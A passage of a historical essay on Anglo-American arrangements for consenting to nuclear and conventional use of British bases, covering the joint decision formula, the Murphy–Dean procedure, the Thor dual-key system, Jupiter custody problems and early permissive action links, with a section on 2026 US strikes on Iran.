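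Arneson put together a file on the episode on 16 January 1953, four days before Eisenhower took office. It was useful in March, when the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, came to ask for Truman's private assurance to be renewed. Dulles refused and sent Eisenhower a long paper explaining why refusal was possible and necessary. Both men thought of nuclear weapons as another kind of ammunition and opposed special restrictions on them. They also feared that other NATO countries would hear of the promise and ask for a veto. But Eisenhower told Eden that in an emergency the United States would take every possible step to consult Britain and other allies, a looser assurance that he repeated in 1960.

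### The joint decision formula

Britain had a better claim over the American bases on its own soil. After the Korean War began, the US Air Force started delivering bomb casings to British airfields, though the nuclear cores stayed in the United States and complete weapons did not arrive until 1954. The British Chiefs of Staff wanted a say in how the Americans would use the weapons, and the government sought a commitment that the United States would not launch a nuclear strike from those bases without British consent.

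American officials disagreed about how to respond. In the 1951 discussions, the Air Force chief of staff suspected the British of seeking an "implied commitment". Paul Nitze of the State Department opposed any commitment that limited American sovereignty. Acheson was more sympathetic. He said this was a matter of life and death for the British, who wanted to know whether the Americans were "sober and responsible". The administration could hardly refuse a host government outright, so it let British ministers use the phrase "joint decision" when they explained the policy to the House of Commons.

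Churchill obtained a public version of the understanding when he visited Washington in January 1952. He had asked for consultation in case the United States took the initiative in "bringing things to a point". In the communiqué (Truman Library, 1952), the two governments reaffirmed that American use of the bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time.

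That qualification could mean that both governments must agree after considering the situation, or that the situation determines whether there is a joint decision at all. British ministers have defended the first reading in Parliament. The American reading was closer to the second, since Truman had accepted the wording as a promise to consult if Britain's bases were involved and time permitted.

The formula also doesn't name the people who decide, set a deadline, define an emergency or provide for disagreement. Its most natural reading is probably that if one government refuses, there is no joint decision and the bombers stay on the ground, which is why British ministers could claim a veto without lying. But a president who had just lost several cities could easily have argued that circumstances no longer allowed a discussion.

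### The Murphy–Dean procedure of 1958

For six years nobody had written down how a joint decision would be made. By 1958 this was a domestic political problem for Harold Macmillan, prime minister since 1957. American bombers were taking off from British airfields with nuclear weapons on board, American Thor missiles were due to arrive, and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik had made a sudden missile attack seem possible. Parliament was also pressing for an agreement on consultation, and Britain was drawing up its own retaliation procedures for the first time (Jones 2024, *A matter of joint decision*).

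On 24 April Macmillan proposed talks, and Eisenhower accepted within a week. Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, led the two sides. An American official who briefed Murphy guessed that Britain feared both that the Americans might fail to come to its defence in time and that they might drag it into a war the United States had started. He also advised that the United States could not accept any limit on its freedom of action.

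The British sent the Americans an aide-mémoire of 14 May, the British Embassy's *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal* (1958). They assumed that bombers were the main threat, that an attack without any warning signs was unlikely, and that nobody would take the final decision to retaliate until a Soviet attack was confirmed. Radar might give as little as 40 minutes' warning, and intelligence might not add much to that, so they thought it prudent to fit the whole decision into 40 minutes.

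Murphy and Dean signed the final procedure, *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), on 7 June. It distinguishes strategic warning (early intelligence that an enemy intends to attack) from tactical warning (positive evidence that an attack is imminent or under way). Strategic warning would allow time to ready the bombers and for the president and prime minister to confer. Under the British proposal, the Cabinet would also meet with the Chiefs of Staff at this stage.

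Tactical warning was the harder case. The list below takes the American steps from the declassified report and the British steps from the aide-mémoire, because the report omits most of the British ones.

1. Radar stations pass their warning to the headquarters of Fighter Command at Stanmore, north of London. Its commander alerts the Air Ministry, Bomber Command and the American bomber division in Britain.
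2. The Chief of the Air Staff orders the British bombers to immediate readiness. He may send them into the air to save them from destruction on the ground, but they must not pass a specified line without further orders. The head of the US Strategic Air Command may launch his alert force under the same restriction.
3. The Chief of the Air Staff tells the prime minister what he has done and when the bombers will reach the line. Certain ministers and the Chiefs of Staff go straight to the prime minister. In Washington the secretary of defense informs the president, and the Joint Chiefs send prepared alert messages to their commanders and to the British Chiefs of Staff.
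4. The president and the prime minister speak to each other personally about a joint decision.
5. If they agree, the prime minister authorises the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff to carry out the British war plans. On the president's authorisation, the Joint Chiefs put the American plans into effect and confirm that commanders may use atomic weapons.

The procedure doesn't specify who places the call, because each side's annex has its own leader speak to the other. It also has no step for a failed connection or a disagreement. In the American annex, the order to attack follows "upon the President's authorization", with no separate check that the prime minister has agreed. Officers who followed the annex exactly could have launched from Britain after the prime minister refused during the call, although the president would then have broken the basic understanding set out in the body of the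 report.

The stop line was probably the most useful part for a prime minister, because it separated launching the bombers from committing them to attack. Without it, military commanders would have had to choose between losing the bombers on the ground and starting a nuclear war before the two leaders had spoken. A missile cannot be held at a stop line after launch, and the British conceded in the aide-mémoire that they would need different arrangements once ballistic missiles became the main threat.

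Murphy–Dean covered only forces in Britain: the American bombers, the Thor missiles, and British bombers carrying American weapons. The United States also kept the right to withdraw its aircraft from Britain and redeploy them. A president who expected Britain to refuse could therefore have moved the bombers to another country before attacking, without breaking any promise to Britain.

The Murphy–Dean procedure also did little about the danger that had sent Attlee to Washington, that the United States would use the bomb first in a war in Asia. It concerned the response to a Soviet attack. In the aide-mémoire, the British simply assumed that a Western decision to use strategic nuclear weapons first would leave time for "the normal procedure of consultation between governments".

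Unlike Truman's assurance, the understanding lasted. British officials asked for a renewal whenever either country changed its leader. Kennedy confirmed a two-page summary in February 1961, and Johnson, Nixon and later presidents did the same when asked. As far as the National Security Archive can tell, presidents always accepted Britain's proposed revisions. One revision in 1961 excluded British bombers with British weapons, which shows that Britain also wanted freedom of action. Renewal was easy partly because the text required so little of a president, and because both governments kept it secret from the other allies. In 1965 Britain obtained a joint decision over American nuclear depth charges stored in Cornwall for the Dutch navy, and the State Department recommended telling the Dutch nothing about the basic understanding.

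The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 restored the technical exchange that Congress had cut off in 1946. This exchange of nuclear information and materials became a "major element" in the relationship, according to the National Security Archive. Britain could again get American help with its own weapons, but the agreement did not restore the veto, so Britain's say over American weapons still depended on the joint decision formula.

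### Orders given in advance

Under Murphy–Dean the president would speak to the prime minister, but Eisenhower was also preparing for a war in which nobody could reach the president. In May 1957 he approved guidelines that let certain senior commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a specific order from him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces how Eisenhower tightened the detailed instructions over the next three years because he worried that a commander might assume this authority by accident or on false information.

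Commanders had the most freedom when defending against incoming bombers and submarines. In other cases, the National Security Archive explains, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president first, as long as this didn't endanger his command. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States itself and the president couldn't be reached, the head of the Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack Soviet territory. If Soviet forces attacked only American forces overseas, the commander there could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not automatically against the Soviet Union. Burr notes that such an attack did not have to be nuclear. The American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in West Germany in response to an invasion by tanks.

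These orders made some allowance for the promises to allies. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces part of the instructions to the Strategic Air Command, which made retaliation from friendly foreign territory subject to any agreements with the government there. On paper, a general who had lost contact with Washington still had to take the joint decision into account before launching from Britain. But the Murphy–Dean agreement provided for the prime minister to talk to the president, and had no procedure for a general to consult the prime minister. The general could also attack from anywhere else without British involvement.

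In the late 1950s Washington agreed that the US Air Force needed high-level Canadian approval before firing nuclear air defence missiles over Canada, but the National Security Archive judges that the president's advance authorisations "effectively mooted" this requirement. Canadian officials worked out that these authorisations existed, and by 1965 they wanted matching emergency arrangements of their own.

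American leaders understood the conflict. On 27 June 1958, 20 days after Murphy and Dean signed their report, Eisenhower reviewed a draft of the instructions with Dulles and others. Dulles warned that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s.

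The British had guessed part of this, writing in their aide-mémoire that the American commander in Europe probably had the authority to use American forces to repel an attack on those forces. They therefore insisted that any use of his bombers in Britain still required a joint decision. A 1959 addendum to Murphy–Dean set out procedures for those aircraft.

### The cruise missile debate of 1983

The formula was over thirty years old when the British public began to look at it closely. In December 1979 NATO decided to base new American missiles in Europe, including ground-launched cruise missiles in Britain. The British government considered and rejected a dual key at that time, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1983). By early 1983, with the missiles due at the end of the year, many MPs wanted to know why the government had rejected it.

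The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, answered mainly by citing the cost. He told the Commons on 1 February that the United States would own and operate the missiles, and that a dual key could mean buying them for many hundreds of millions of pounds and finding over 1,000 British personnel to run them (Hansard). He later said the estimate was for 160 missiles over ten years (Hansard, *Cruise missiles*). MPs were soon asking about a figure of £1 billion. His deputy, Peter Blaker, told them that every earlier dual key had been based on owning the weapon but not its warhead (Hansard).

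This was historically accurate but a weak argument, because a British officer could have held a lock on an American launcher without Britain owning the missile. The government's other reason, that it was satisfied with joint decision, was probably the important one, particularly as ministers privately worried that asking for a key would look like a loss of confidence in the United States. Hansard for 7 February records critics' complaints in the Commons that ministers had not been frank about the subject.

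Margaret Thatcher's government then updated the understanding and announced in May that joint decision applied to cruise missiles both on their bases and off them, where the crews planned to fire. On 12 July, Thatcher told the Commons that joint decision "means exactly what it says" (Hansard). No such weapon could be fired unless both leaders decided to fire it, and Reagan had called this tantamount to a veto. An opposition MP responded, "Gullible lady". In a letter of 2 December, Thatcher (1983) wrote that there was "no possibility" of firing cruise missiles from British territory without the prime minister's agreement.

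Thatcher recalled in an interview with ITN that Reagan had agreed that joint decision implied a British veto. His remark went further than the 1952 communiqué, which does not mention a veto. It had some value as a promise, because a president who gives that interpretation in public would find it embarrassing to act on a different one.

But as far as anyone outside the two governments could tell, the promise was not in the agreement. When MPs asked Thatcher to publish the arrangements that she and Reagan had reaffirmed in 1981, she replied, according to Hansard, that she had nothing to add. The following year a peer asked the government to quote the words of Reagan that it relied on. The defence minister Lord Trefgarne answered, in Hansard's *Cruise missiles firing control*, that the government relied on the understanding itself, not on any public statements. The understanding was secret,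 so Parliament could not check its wording or the government's claim about it.

Thatcher seems to have had one president's promise that weapons on British soil would not be fired without her consent, but no lock to enforce it. The promise would probably have held in a slow crisis, when Reagan had time to call her and the missile convoys needed help from the British authorities to leave their bases. In a sudden attack, Thatcher would have faced the same problem as Macmillan, with less warning. No president ever asked a prime minister for a joint decision to fire, so the nuclear formula remains untested.

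### American bombers and the war with Iran in 2026

British governments have had to decide whether to allow conventional attacks from their bases. As worded, the 1952 formula covers these too, since it refers to "the use of these bases in an emergency" and does not mention nuclear weapons. In the most recent case, Trump asked to use British bases in support of a war with Iran, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, at first refused. Starmer wanted to be sure that any military action was legal, according to The Algemeiner's *UK Approves US Use of British Bases to Strike Iran Missile Sites* (2026).

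The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a statement to the Commons, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Starmer said that Britain had deliberately stayed out of these first strikes and that Trump had disagreed with that decision. Starmer's refusal kept British bases out of the attack but did not prevent it.

Starmer changed his position on 1 March, after Iran fired missiles at British allies across the region. He accepted a new American request to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers, which he called a "specific and limited defensive purpose". A source told Bloomberg that the permission covered RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean (The Business Times, *Starmer grants US limited use of UK bases in shift of stance*, 2026). On 20 March ministers confirmed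 that the permission also included strikes on missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz (Arise TV, *UK grants US access to military bases for strikes on Iran*, 2026).

It is harder to say whether Britain could enforce the limit. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether a distinction between defending allies and joining the war is realistic once aircraft are in a theatre of war. In *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), the campaign group Drone Wars UK sees significant difficulties in keeping American missions within the limit, given who commands them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026), an MP asked whether the government would assess the legality of each use of a base, and the Ministry of Defence replied that it considered permissions case by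 case. That reply does not clearly commit the ministry to checking every mission.

The condition may still have had some effect. Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher quoted in RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), expected the number of flights from Britain to stay modest unless the policy changed, and thought they would focus on Iran's long-range missiles. If he was right, Britain couldn't stop the war but could influence how much of it the United States fought from British bases.

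Both answers had drawbacks for Britain. Refusing permission drew repeated criticism of Starmer from Trump, at a time when Britain had said it would not carry out its agreement to return the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius without Trump's approval. Granting permission exposed the bases to retaliation. Iran's foreign minister accused Starmer of endangering British lives, and Iran fired two missiles towards Diego Garcia, though Westminster Brief's *Middle East* records a minister's assurance that neither got close.

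A nuclear request would differ in ways that mostly weaken the ally. Starmer could refuse one request, take legal advice, watch the war develop and accept a narrower request later. Macmillan's officials allowed for 40 minutes, and nobody can take back permission for a nuclear strike after seeing the results. But a prime minister would have much stronger reasons to refuse a nuclear strike, so Starmer's quick change of mind over conventional bombing is only weak evidence about a nuclear decision.

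Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the permission in place in July, according to i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* attributes the news to Bloomberg and reports that the government still classed the strikes as defensive.

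## Two keys on one missile in Britain's Thor force

Britain had more control over the Thor missiles than over the American bombers at its airfields. For the bombers, a prime minister had to rely on the president to keep a promise, but a Thor could not launch until a British officer had turned a key.

Thor was an American rocket with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of about 1,500 nautical miles. It could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England but not from the United States, and the US Air Force wanted it in England as a stopgap until intercontinental missiles were ready. American officials began sounding out the British informally early in 1956 and raised the idea with the defence minister that July. The Suez crisis interrupted the talks, and afterwards, as Twigge and Scott recount in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, Thor became a useful way to repair relations. Eisenhower and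 Macmillan agreed on it in principle in March 1957. The Air Ministry had doubts about the missile and feared that buying it would endanger Blue Streak, the rocket Britain was developing itself.

The launch of Sputnik that October put the Americans in a hurry. The British ambassador in Washington, Sir Harold Caccia, hoped to turn this "to our special advantage". The Americans had planned to man some of the squadrons themselves, but gave this up within days because of political opposition in Britain.

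The British government also needed something to show Parliament, where Labour was attacking it for having so little control over American nuclear operations in the country. It asked for a clause on missiles at American bases that, according to a message to Dulles, "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". A draft technical agreement of late January 1958 went further, setting out a two-key system that would give Britain some actual control.

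### The agreement of 22 February 1958

Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), the United States supplied the missiles and Britain the sites. British airmen would operate the missiles, and Britain would own them as soon as it could man them. The warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control", as American law required. The agreement would run for at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice. These terms made it harder to cancel than Truman's spoken promise to Attlee.

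Paragraph 7 made launching the missiles "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". They would decide based on the circumstances at the time, "having regard to" Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

The Americans had insisted on mentioning Article 5. Under their draft, the two governments would make any joint decision in the light of that undertaking, but Macmillan got this softened six days before the signing. The change probably mattered, because if Soviet forces had attacked only the United States, the American wording would have made it harder for a prime minister who wanted to refuse to argue that Britain was free to keep its missiles on the ground. Macmillan also removed a provision that American crews would man the first squadron if the British weren't ready. The final text included all the wording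 he had proposed in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (Macmillan, 1958). In his reply, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1958), Eisenhower also promised to try to stop American officials from mentioning the possibility of American crews.

The published agreement doesn't mention keys. When the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, presented it to the Commons on 24 February, he said that launching would require a "joint positive decision" by governments, "not military commanders" (Hansard (1958)). When an MP asked at what level the decision would be made, Sandys answered that it would work like decisions under the Attlee–Truman agreement. Another MP asked, "What are those?" Murphy and Dean did not write the procedure down until June.

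Britain owned the Thor missiles, which only British crews could launch, but the United States owned the warheads. In an April 1957 statement to Parliament, quoted in Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, Macmillan said that the Americans would have "negative control" through the warhead, but that it was "absolutely untrue" that the president would decide when to launch. Control would be shared only as long as Britain relied on American warheads, and Britain never made its own for Thor.

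### From the order to the firing

The force was complete by April 1960. Its 60 missiles stood in groups of three at four main bases and 16 smaller sites, all old wartime airfields. At each site an RAF launch control officer, usually a flight lieutenant, commanded a small crew that included one American, the authentication officer.

A launch needed two coded orders. The British order went from the prime minister through the Air Ministry and Bomber Command to the squadron. The American order went from the president through Strategic Air Command and its 7th Air Division in Britain. Each officer acted on the order from his own side. The museum describes five phases in the countdown.

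1. The British officer turns his key to "Start". The crew's equipment checks the missile and its target data.
2. The shelter rolls back and the missile is raised upright.
3. Kerosene and liquid oxygen flow into the tanks.
4. The missile switches to its own power supply. The American officer turns his key from "Peace" to "War", which arms the warhead.
5. The oxygen is topped up, the tanks reach pressure and the engines start.

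A former launch control officer told Twigge and Scott that the keys were turned in the fifth phase, after authenticated launch codes had arrived. On either account, the American acted in roughly the last three minutes of a 15-minute countdown. Crews had cut the countdown to 13 or 14 minutes by August 1961. One officer recalled that the missiles around Driffield, in Yorkshire, could launch in nine minutes because engineers had modified them to take on fuel while being raised.

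The crew could also pause the countdown. According to Twigge and Scott, a missile could be held upright and empty, eight minutes from launch, or fuelled, two minutes from launch (the museum gives about six minutes and three). A fuelled missile could be held for only two hours before the liquid oxygen froze parts of it, and it then needed six hours to recover. So no more than 15 of the 60 missiles could be held fuelled at once.

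These holds worked somewhat like the line that bombers could not cross without further orders. In 1959 the Air Ministry planned to bring the Thors to eight minutes from launch when the British bombers took off, and to fire them when the government decided not to recall the bombers. The vice chief of the air staff called firing the missiles and letting the bombers continue "one and the same decision". A prime minister could therefore delay for a while without refusing to fire, which would have been impossible if the only choices were to fire or not.

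### What each side could do if the other refused

If the president had refused, the British crew could still have raised and fuelled the missile. But the warhead would have stayed unarmed, and by the museum's account the countdown would not have continued to launch.

The American lock had flaws. In 1960 an RAF officer leaned on the American keyway and armed a Thor by accident. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then fixed the fault in every missile. Sandys had assured the Commons that an accidental launch was impossible, but British officials later learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles at the same time. Another former launch control officer said that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. The Americans never fitted Thor with the coded locks they later put on other weapons,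 and Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis.

An American officer whose British colleagues refused to launch would have been in a much weaker position. He was the only American in the launch procedure, and his key armed the warhead, but he could not start the rocket. Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto. The United States could have demanded its warheads back, but it would then have had no missiles in Britain to carry them.

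The Americans had originally planned to keep tighter control by storing the warheads until a crisis. Making the missiles operational would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases, and British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. With warheads already attached, the missiles could fire in 15 minutes, so in May 1960 the two governments decided to attach them. Herter, by then secretary of state, received a written complaint that the only real American control left was one of the firing keys, and that Britain, which held the other, could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

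The keys also ensured only that two officers were willing to turn them, not that a president and a prime minister had agreed. Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, had delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions, and Eisenhower had given the head of Strategic Air Command similar authority. If an attack had cut off both capitals, these two commanders could conceivably have launched the Thors together, despite what Sandys had told the Commons.

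### American bombs in British bombers

The RAF's bombers worked under a different arrangement, called Project E. Britain had only 14 atomic bombs in 1956 and was building bombers faster than it could arm them. In 1957 the United States agreed to store bombs for these aircraft at RAF airfields, under American guard, and the president could release the bombs in an emergency.

Project E did not need a second key because each country could already block an attack. The Americans kept the bombs in a fenced compound that British staff were not allowed to enter, and British pilots could stay on the ground. The Americans had to decide earlier than with Thor, because after the handover the bomb was in a British aircraft with a British crew.

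The RAF found this arrangement awkward. The handover added ten minutes to the bombers' reaction time. Because Americans had to guard the bombs at all times, the RAF could not scatter the armed bombers to other airfields, where they would have been harder to destroy.

The RAF, which held one of the Thor keys, also objected in principle to an ally's veto over its own bombers. Sandys and the chief of the air staff, Sir Dermot Boyle, wanted Britain to be able to start a nuclear war on its own, which was impossible if half the bombers needed American permission. The RAF's director of plans worried that as long as Project E continued, the Americans might underestimate Britain's independent strength and give its views less weight. In July 1960 the Air Council decided to replace the American bombs in the strategic force with British ones by the end of 1962, though bombers assigned to NATO kept American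 bombs for some years longer.

### October 1962

The Thors came closest to use in the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove nuclear missiles from Cuba. Strategic Air Command had been at its second-highest level of alert since 24 October. At 11 a.m. on Saturday 27 October, Macmillan told the chief of the air staff that he did not want Bomber Command alerted, but that it should be ready to act if necessary. Two hours later Bomber Command went to Alert Condition 3, which Cross could order without asking ministers.

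Normally about 39 of the Thors were between 15 and 30 minutes from launch. During the crisis, Cross's command brought 59 of the 60 to 15 minutes from launch, "simply by use of the telephone". According to Twigge and Scott, Cross apparently did this without consulting the Americans, although 7th Air Division must have noticed and was in touch with Strategic Air Command. Cross recalled trying to reach Strategic Air Command and finding "no one at the end of the phone" until the crisis was over. Kennedy received reports on the readiness of the American Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, but not on the Thors.

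The political scientist Scott Sagan suggests that Cross acted ahead of his civilian superiors. Twigge and Scott disagree, because the alert was within his powers and followed a call from the chief of the air staff. The records may be incomplete, however. Michael Robinson, who commanded a squadron of Victor bombers at RAF Wittering, recalled in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 26* (2001) that his crews spent several hours of that Saturday in their cockpits, at five minutes' readiness, with a thermonuclear bomb in each aircraft. His account is hard to reconcile with a letter Cross wrote four days later, in which he said that he could not order most of his aircraft to readiness for fear of upsetting the negotiations.

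Cross could make the missiles ready without American consent, but neither he nor Strategic Air Command could fire them alone. Either government could have blocked a launch by refusing, and either officer holding a key could have blocked one at his site. The American officers usually kept their keys in a safe, but during the crisis they wore them around their necks, as the British did.

Macmillan may not have been willing to refuse. Caccia, by then the most senior official at the Foreign Office, advised on the 27th that Kennedy would tell the prime minister before attacking Cuba, but that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". Caccia thought that if Macmillan then asked for more time, Kennedy would conclude that Britain "had wanted to chicken out", and the relationship would suffer lasting damage. His advice is only indirect evidence about the keys, because it concerned an attack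 by American forces, over which Britain had no veto. But an official who thought that even asking for a delay would harm the relationship is unlikely to have found it easier to advise a refusal.

On the evening of the 26th, Macmillan proposed to Kennedy that Britain immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision while talks went on, to help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face. He later drafted a message to Khrushchev with the same offer. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, passed on the president's view that the proposal was "not yet right". Macmillan's colleagues were already worried that it looked like appeasement, and he did not send the message. Britain owned the missiles and could have withheld its keys without anyone's permission, but it asked Washington first and dropped the idea when Washington wasn't interested.

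### Sixty missiles and the rest of the arsenal

If Kennedy had decided on a nuclear strike that weekend and Macmillan had refused to take part, the Thors would have stayed in their shelters. The joint decision formula would also have covered the American bombers in Britain, but no American weapon based elsewhere. Twigge and Scott put the number of American warheads able to strike the Soviet Union at about 5,000, and the 60 Thors were equivalent to a little over 1 per cent of that.

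A refusal would have hurt the Americans more than the proportion suggests. Under the war plan in force that autumn, the Thors and the British bombers together targeted 16 cities, 44 airfields and 30 other military sites, which American planners would have had to reassign or leave alone. A refusal would have hurt more in 1959, when the United States had very few missiles at home that could reach the Soviet Union. Even then, a president determined to attack could still have launched a smaller strike.

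The veto would also have done little to keep Britain safe. The missiles stood above ground and took 15 minutes to launch, so the Soviet Union had a strong reason to destroy them at the start of a war, before it could know whether Britain would fire. An American journalist had compared them to the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Labour argued that Thor could only be a first-strike weapon.

### The end of the Thor veto

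Britain gave up Thor partly because the missiles were vulnerable. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the British in 1962 that the United States would not support Thor after October 1964. The RAF considered keeping the missiles longer, but the chief of the air staff warned that doing so would almost certainly mean cuts to the rest of the nuclear force. In July the new defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, told colleagues that Thor was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent", could never be a satisfactory weapon for striking back, and required too much money and manpower. Each group of 15 missiles needed about 1,000 people. The government announced the decision in August, two months before the Cuban crisis.

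After the crisis, Cross asked to postpone the stand-down until at least April 1964, arguing that "systems at readiness" were what counted with American professionals. Thorneycroft did not agree, and the last squadrons stood down in August 1963.

The Thor veto applied only to particular missiles, so it ended when the Americans flew them home. Nobody had to cancel it, whereas the United States had to bargain its way out of the Quebec clause. The British government had chosen to give up the missiles largely to save money, and because it preferred weapons it could use alone. That left it with only the joint decision formula, and it had no key to the cruise missiles that arrived in 1983.

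## Jupiter missiles, American custody and coded locks

The United States offered its continental allies Jupiter, a missile much like Thor. It also burned liquid fuel, carried a thermonuclear warhead and could be ready to fire in 15 minutes. NATO unanimously approved such missiles for Europe after Sputnik, but Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, recounts that most members then refused to take any. They feared antagonising the Soviet Union, and many also feared opposition at home. Only Italy and Turkey accepted.

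Italy took 30 missiles at ten launch sites, the last of which was working by June 1961. Turkey signed for 15 in October 1959, and its five sites around İzmir were ready by April 1962. Each host country owned its missiles, while the United States owned the warheads. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, had the Turkish missiles at his disposal in peace and war. According to Seydi (2010), in *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he could launch them only with the consent of the American and Turkish governments. An Italian government paper in the National Security Archive describes the same rule for Italy. Italian airmen operated Italy's missiles, but Turkey agreed to let Americans man its missiles at first, so it was initially less able to enforce its right of consent.

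On paper, Italy and Turkey had about the same veto as Britain had over Thor, but they had less to bargain with. Unlike Britain, they had no nuclear weapons of their own, and they valued Jupiter largely for the standing it gave them in the alliance. Their main asset was that they had agreed to host the missiles when other allies refused. This gave them considerable leverage while the Americans were looking for sites, but much less once submarines and intercontinental missiles could cover the same targets. Members of Congress also trusted them less. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy seemed to assume that only Britain was a reliable place for nuclear weapons on land.

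### What stood between a crew and a launch

In 1958 the Defense Department assured Congress that it would keep American warheads apart from allied missiles and aircraft. But the two-key missiles were kept with their warheads attached. Ramey, who worked for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy when he wrote *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, judged that this was joint custody at most. He complained that the committee was officially told about the system only after it asked. The Defense Department kept the system classified as secret even after newspapers had printed photographs of the keys.

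In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories went with them. In a letter to Kennedy the following February, the committee (1961) called the custody system "fictional" and warned him of the danger of unauthorised use. Its report also opposed building the Jupiter sites in Turkey and suggested giving NATO Polaris submarines instead.

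Holifield was blunter in a closed meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the transcript, *Executive Session* (1962), he told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the United States had for practical purposes turned custody over to its allies and kept only "a token custody". He especially criticized keeping aircraft on alert with bombs aboard, because the Defense Department had left both the security and the possession of those bombs to a foreign country. He worried about spies, saboteurs and "a Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments. At one base the Americans had depended on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

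The most detailed description of a Jupiter site is in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a report by a State Department observer who accompanied Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission officials on a second inspection in April 1962. Holifield thought this inspection showed great improvement, so conditions in 1960 were presumably worse.

Each site had three missiles standing upright, with warheads attached and targets set, inside two fences topped with barbed wire. The host country supplied the gate guards, a guard for each missile, and two more guards who patrolled outside at night. Normally one American airman walked around inside to keep the warheads under "surveillance". He carried a pistol only to protect himself, and officials repeatedly told the visitors that he was not a guard. The Air Force was thinking of replacing him with an alarm.

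The more important American sat in the launch control van. While on duty he wore three keys, one for each missile, which the crew needed to fuel the missiles and prepare them for firing. The host country kept a separate firing key in a safe. The officer with the combination was supposed to take it out only on an authenticated order from NATO headquarters.

So an allied crew that wanted to fire without American permission had to take the keys from one man. The Americans would have had a harder time taking back their warheads. The warheads sat on top of upright missiles, and only the host's crew operated the equipment that lowered them, so the Americans needed the host's cooperation even to begin. Flying all the warheads out would have taken an estimated 45 hours, or about 24 with better equipment. The observer called American custody "essentially symbolic" and found it hard to see how Washington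 could have told the Soviet government that its custody was exclusive.

He concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the weapons whenever they felt the need, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. He thought it prudent to assume that a commander whose troops were in danger would use everything he had, though he didn't expect treachery.

### From a guard to a code

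On the 1960 trip, Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, suggested as a remedy an electronic device on the weapon, with a master control that Americans would hold. An Atomic Energy Commissioner was also on the trip, and the commission's laboratories began work soon after the group returned. The device became the permissive action link, or PAL, usually called a permissive link at the time.

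Kennedy dealt with the missiles and their security together. A list of his directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists includes one from April 1961 on deploying missiles to Turkey, followed by one on improving the security of nuclear weapons in NATO. A year later he decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). That decision made the custody problem more pressing.

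His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices on 29 May 1962 in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might be for, in order of difficulty:

- to stop a deranged individual
- to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control
- to prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
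- to make weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them by force

Wiesner thought existing precautions already did part of the first job, and that the equipment then available would probably finish it and deter soldiers from unauthorised use. The equipment could not fully protect a captured weapon, because the captors would have time to work on the lock. To prevent that, he wrote, engineers would have to make the weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

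The best version was an electromechanical lock on the bomb or warhead that kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. Some older bombs would get a cruder substitute, a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For several short-range weapons, the plug would go into a safe that could destroy its contents.

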